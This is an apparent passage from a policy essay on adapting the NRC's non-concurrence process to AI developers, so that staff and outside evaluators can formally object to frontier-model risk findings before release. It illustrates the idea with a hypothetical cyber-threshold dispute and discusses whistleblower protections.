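The NRC's practice of deciding who may file by role would also work at a developer, except for the ban on contractors. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate its cyber abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access to models as employees have. These evaluators should be able to file too. They worry less about a manager's appraisal, though an evaluation firm may still want to be hired again.

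Managers could also keep a likely objector off the list, as they can at the NRC. The Responsible Scaling Officer, or someone in a similar post, could have the right to add an employee the team had left out. This would take little effort, and it seems more important at a company where a small team does all the testing in one field.

### Answering the objection before the decision

A written answer may be even more useful at an AI developer than at the NRC, because the thresholds are less settled. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was below a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." When a finding depends this much on judgment, a test score can't settle a dispute between two experts. Management should have to explain why it agrees with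 one of them, in enough detail for a third expert to check.

The completed answer should then go back to everyone who has signed. Anthropic already promises to share the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, but they get it after the decision has been made. The NRC shows the objection to fewer people, while they can still withdraw their agreement. This timing matters when one finding depends on another. For example, an engineer may have accepted lighter filters only because the cyber team had put the model below the threshold.

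Finding an approver above the signer is harder. For a finding that a team leader signs, the developer could use the next executive up. OpenAI's research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to a statement it gave for TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI was disputing a report that it had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. If the cyber leader signed a finding, Jain would be the approver under the NRC's rule.

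When the chief executive makes the final decision, there is no higher-ranking manager to handle an objection. The NRC has the same problem with documents that the EDO signs, and solves it badly by having a subordinate handle the objection. A developer could instead use a member of the board's safety committee or, at Anthropic, a trustee. Neither could judge a cyber test alone, so they would need a technically skilled coordinator from outside the team that ran the test.

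### What the board and the public would see

Anthropic comes closest to the NRC's practice in what it sends to its leaders. The chief executive gets the internal feedback before deciding, but the board and the trust get it only afterward, unless they have to approve the report. A developer could instead send unresolved objections to the board before a release, while directors can still ask for a delay, much as the commissioners got Region III's objection before they voted.

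The board should get the objector's own words, because a manager who summarises an argument before rejecting it can easily weaken it without meaning to. The company should also make the record hard to alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts of AI agents' activity in write-once storage, which prevents later edits. Objections could be stored the same way.

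By default, the NRC keeps the non-concurrence form non-public, and a developer would have even more reasons to withhold one. A detailed argument about a model's ability to attack computers might help attackers, and it might reveal testing methods to rivals. However, Anthropic already promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in its public reports and to try to justify each one briefly. It could treat dissent the same way, reporting, for example, that one reviewer had not agreed with the cyber finding and giving as much of the reason as was safe to publish.

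The August Risk Report includes a section in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment, so the company could presumably print a dissenting employee's review there too. The employee should be able to stay unnamed, although colleagues would probably guess who it was.

### A hypothetical case: a cyber finding in release week

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on a Friday. Its framework has a critical cyber threshold, which a model crosses if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The example uses a threshold like OpenAI's because Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyber attacks.

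On Monday the cyber team circulates a draft finding that the model is below the threshold, which the team had set in advance at 25 percent. The model broke into 4 of 30 test systems, or 13 percent. But one evaluator has noticed that 12 of the 26 failed attempts ended at a time limit while the model was still making progress. If all 12 had succeeded with more time, the score would have been 16 out of 30, or 53 percent. Four more successes would have been enough to put the score above the threshold, at 27 percent.

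| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday | The evaluator raises the problem informally. The team leader replies that the test plan counts a timeout as a failure. |
| Tuesday | She files a one-page objection that names the draft and the model version. She proposes rerunning the 12 tests with more time, which would take three days, or applying the safeguards for a critical model. Her supervisor adds comments. |
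| Wednesday | The head of safety, as approver, picks a coordinator from another team. The coordinator and the evaluator agree on a summary of the issue, and the reruns start. |
| Thursday | Everyone who signed the draft reads the objection. The engineer who approved lighter filters withdraws her agreement. |
| Friday | The release is due, but the reruns won't finish until Saturday. |

The question posed in Wednesday's summary could decide the case. If the question is whether the team followed its test plan, the answer is yes and the evaluator loses. She needs the coordinator to ask instead whether the company can conclude that the model is below the threshold with 12 attempts unfinished.

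Schedule pressure is greatest on Friday, because the company can speed up the paperwork but not the reruns. Management could wait a few days, release the model with the stronger safeguards, or reply that the team followed its plan and release the model anyway. The last option is the fastest, and it would satisfy a rule that required only a written answer by Friday. NRC managers similarly put the schedule first in the gas reactor case.

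Nobody can know on Friday how many of the reruns will succeed. If management waits and two succeed, the score becomes 20 percent, the finding stands, and the evaluator can agree to a revised draft that reports the timeouts. If five succeed, the score becomes 30 percent, which means the company was about to release a critical model as an ordinary one.

For this reason, when someone raises a serious objection, the best rule is probably to treat the model as above the threshold until someone has answered it. OpenAI did something like this with Astra, whether or not an employee had objected. In August 2026, its early tests could not rule out the Critical level for cyber abilities, and it paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security reported. About three weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the threshold.

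A developer that copied the NRC's exception for signing early should base the exception on whether the release could be reversed. The developer can shut off a model that runs only on its own computers, although that won't undo an attack already carried out. If it lets people download the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can't get them back. No deadline seems important enough to justify releasing weights while an objection like this one is open.

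### What the NRC has that a developer lacks

The non-concurrence process gets some of its strength from institutions outside it. A private company has only partial substitutes for them:

| Institution | What it adds at the NRC | Closest substitute at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector General | Audits the process and investigates misconduct | At Anthropic, a roughly yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures |
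| Freedom of Information Act | Lets anyone request a form and go to court over a refusal | Whatever the company chooses or has a legal duty to publish |
| Civil service protections | Make it harder to dismiss or demote an objector | Company promises and whistleblower law |
| Congress | Can ask for the forms | The board and, at Anthropic, the trust |

Anthropic's yearly review covers procedure, not whether the decisions were right, so a reviewer could confirm that the company collected feedback on a report without asking whether it ignored the best of that feedback. Anthropic also plans for outside experts to comment publicly on its Risk Reports, including where they disagree. But it must complete an outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the trust asks for one. The experts have 30 days to comment, so their views may come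 too late to affect the decision.

The larger difference is that the NRC judges other people's reactors, while a developer judges its own product. An NRC manager earns the same salary whether or not a plant gets its licence. At a developer, the signer, the approver and the objector may all own shares whose value depends partly on the release. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic was thought in September 2026 to be close to one of the largest stock market listings ever. A coordinator from another team would be independent of the evaluators but could still gain financially from the release.

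In this respect a developer is more like a power company whose engineers disagree about their own plant. Those engineers can complain to the NRC, which has inspectors on site and has punished companies for retaliation. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators, who might play part of the NRC's role if the companies let them read internal objections as well as test models.

A developer can also abolish a process that becomes inconvenient. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, that the company could change it at any time, so the policy rested mainly on trust. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes and publishes each new version with a list of differences. The NRC did less for its own revision in March 2026, so being a public agency evidently does not guarantee openness.

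AI developers also have less established knowledge to rely on than the NRC does. An NRC reviewer can compare an objection with detailed regulations and decades of decisions about similar plants. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI has acknowledged it is hard to make safety arguments for AI models as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An approver at an AI developer would therefore more often have to choose between two plausible opinions. This makes a wrong answer harder to detect and makes it riskier to discard the opinion of one of the few people who ran the tests.

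A company could use an internal rule to adopt the features that depend least on outside institutions. The rule would tie each objection to a named draft, define by role who may object, and require a written answer, recirculation of the draft, and enclosure of the objection with the board's file. An independent approver, publication and protection from reprisal are much harder to get without someone outside the company who can insist on them.

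### What whistleblower law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, protects some of the people who would file objections, namely employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports and keep the employee informed about the investigation.

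An evaluator who believed that a release would endanger the public could well qualify, but the one in the hypothetical case might not, because she knows only that the tests were inconclusive. A lawyer for the company could argue that she had found a gap in the evidence but no specific danger. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could help her if the company published the finding without mentioning the timeouts. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and managers who followed their own test plan would probably claim that exemption.

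The law also protects the person who objects but doesn't require anyone to answer the objection, so the evaluator's point about the 12 unfinished attempts could go unanswered before the release. A non-concurrence process would get her an answer, but it wouldn't protect her without a separate rule against reprisal. A developer would need both the process and the rule, and it should state that filing an objection counts as protected activity even if the objection turns out to be wrong.

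Lawmakers could close some of the gap by requiring developers to keep formal objections on file and answer them. Such a law would also stop a company from quietly dropping the process. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Would it only slow releases or absorb dissent?

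The NRC's reviews have historically taken far too long for most model releases, but its new target of 11 to 15 business days is easier to accommodate. OpenAI took about as long to go from its first public warning about Astra to a firm conclusion, and Anthropic gives outside reviewers more time than that. A developer could also start earlier than the NRC does by letting evaluators object to the test plan before anyone runs the tests. In the hypothetical case, an objection to the time limit at that stage would have taken almost no extra time or work.

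A larger share of documents might draw objections at an AI developer than at the NRC. Most NRC decisions are routine, while a developer signs far fewer safety documents and each one matters more. If every major release drew an objection, the process would affect the company's whole schedule. The objections might mean that the releases were too hurried, but executives would be tempted to blame the process.

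A rule that treats a model as dangerous while an objection is open also lets one reviewer delay a release. To prevent abuse, the developer could limit the restriction to a fixed period of perhaps 15 business days and require the reviewer to cite specific evidence. The approver could end the restriction early, but only in writing.

More worryingly, the process could absorb dissent. An employee who might otherwise have resigned or gone to the attorney general could fill in a form, get a polite answer and go back to work. The company could then say it had considered every view. The NRC's record, including the BWRX-300 letter that management left unchanged, doesn't rule this out.

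Even an overruled objection still leaves a written record. If the model later causes the harm that the evaluator predicted, the board can see who knew about the weakness and why they went ahead. Company lawyers may dislike the process for this reason, since a plaintiff could use the same form in court. Managers who expect this may press staff to settle disputes in conversation, and the process would then look unused even though people often disagreed.

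A developer can make it less likely that the process simply absorbs dissent by ensuring that filing an objection doesn't limit an employee's right to go to the board, a regulator or the public. Anthropic has already promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. The board could also check each year how many objections led to a new test, a stronger safeguard or a changed finding. If none ever did, either the company's first drafts didn't need such changes or the objections weren't taken seriously, and an outside evaluator with access to the files should be able to tell which.
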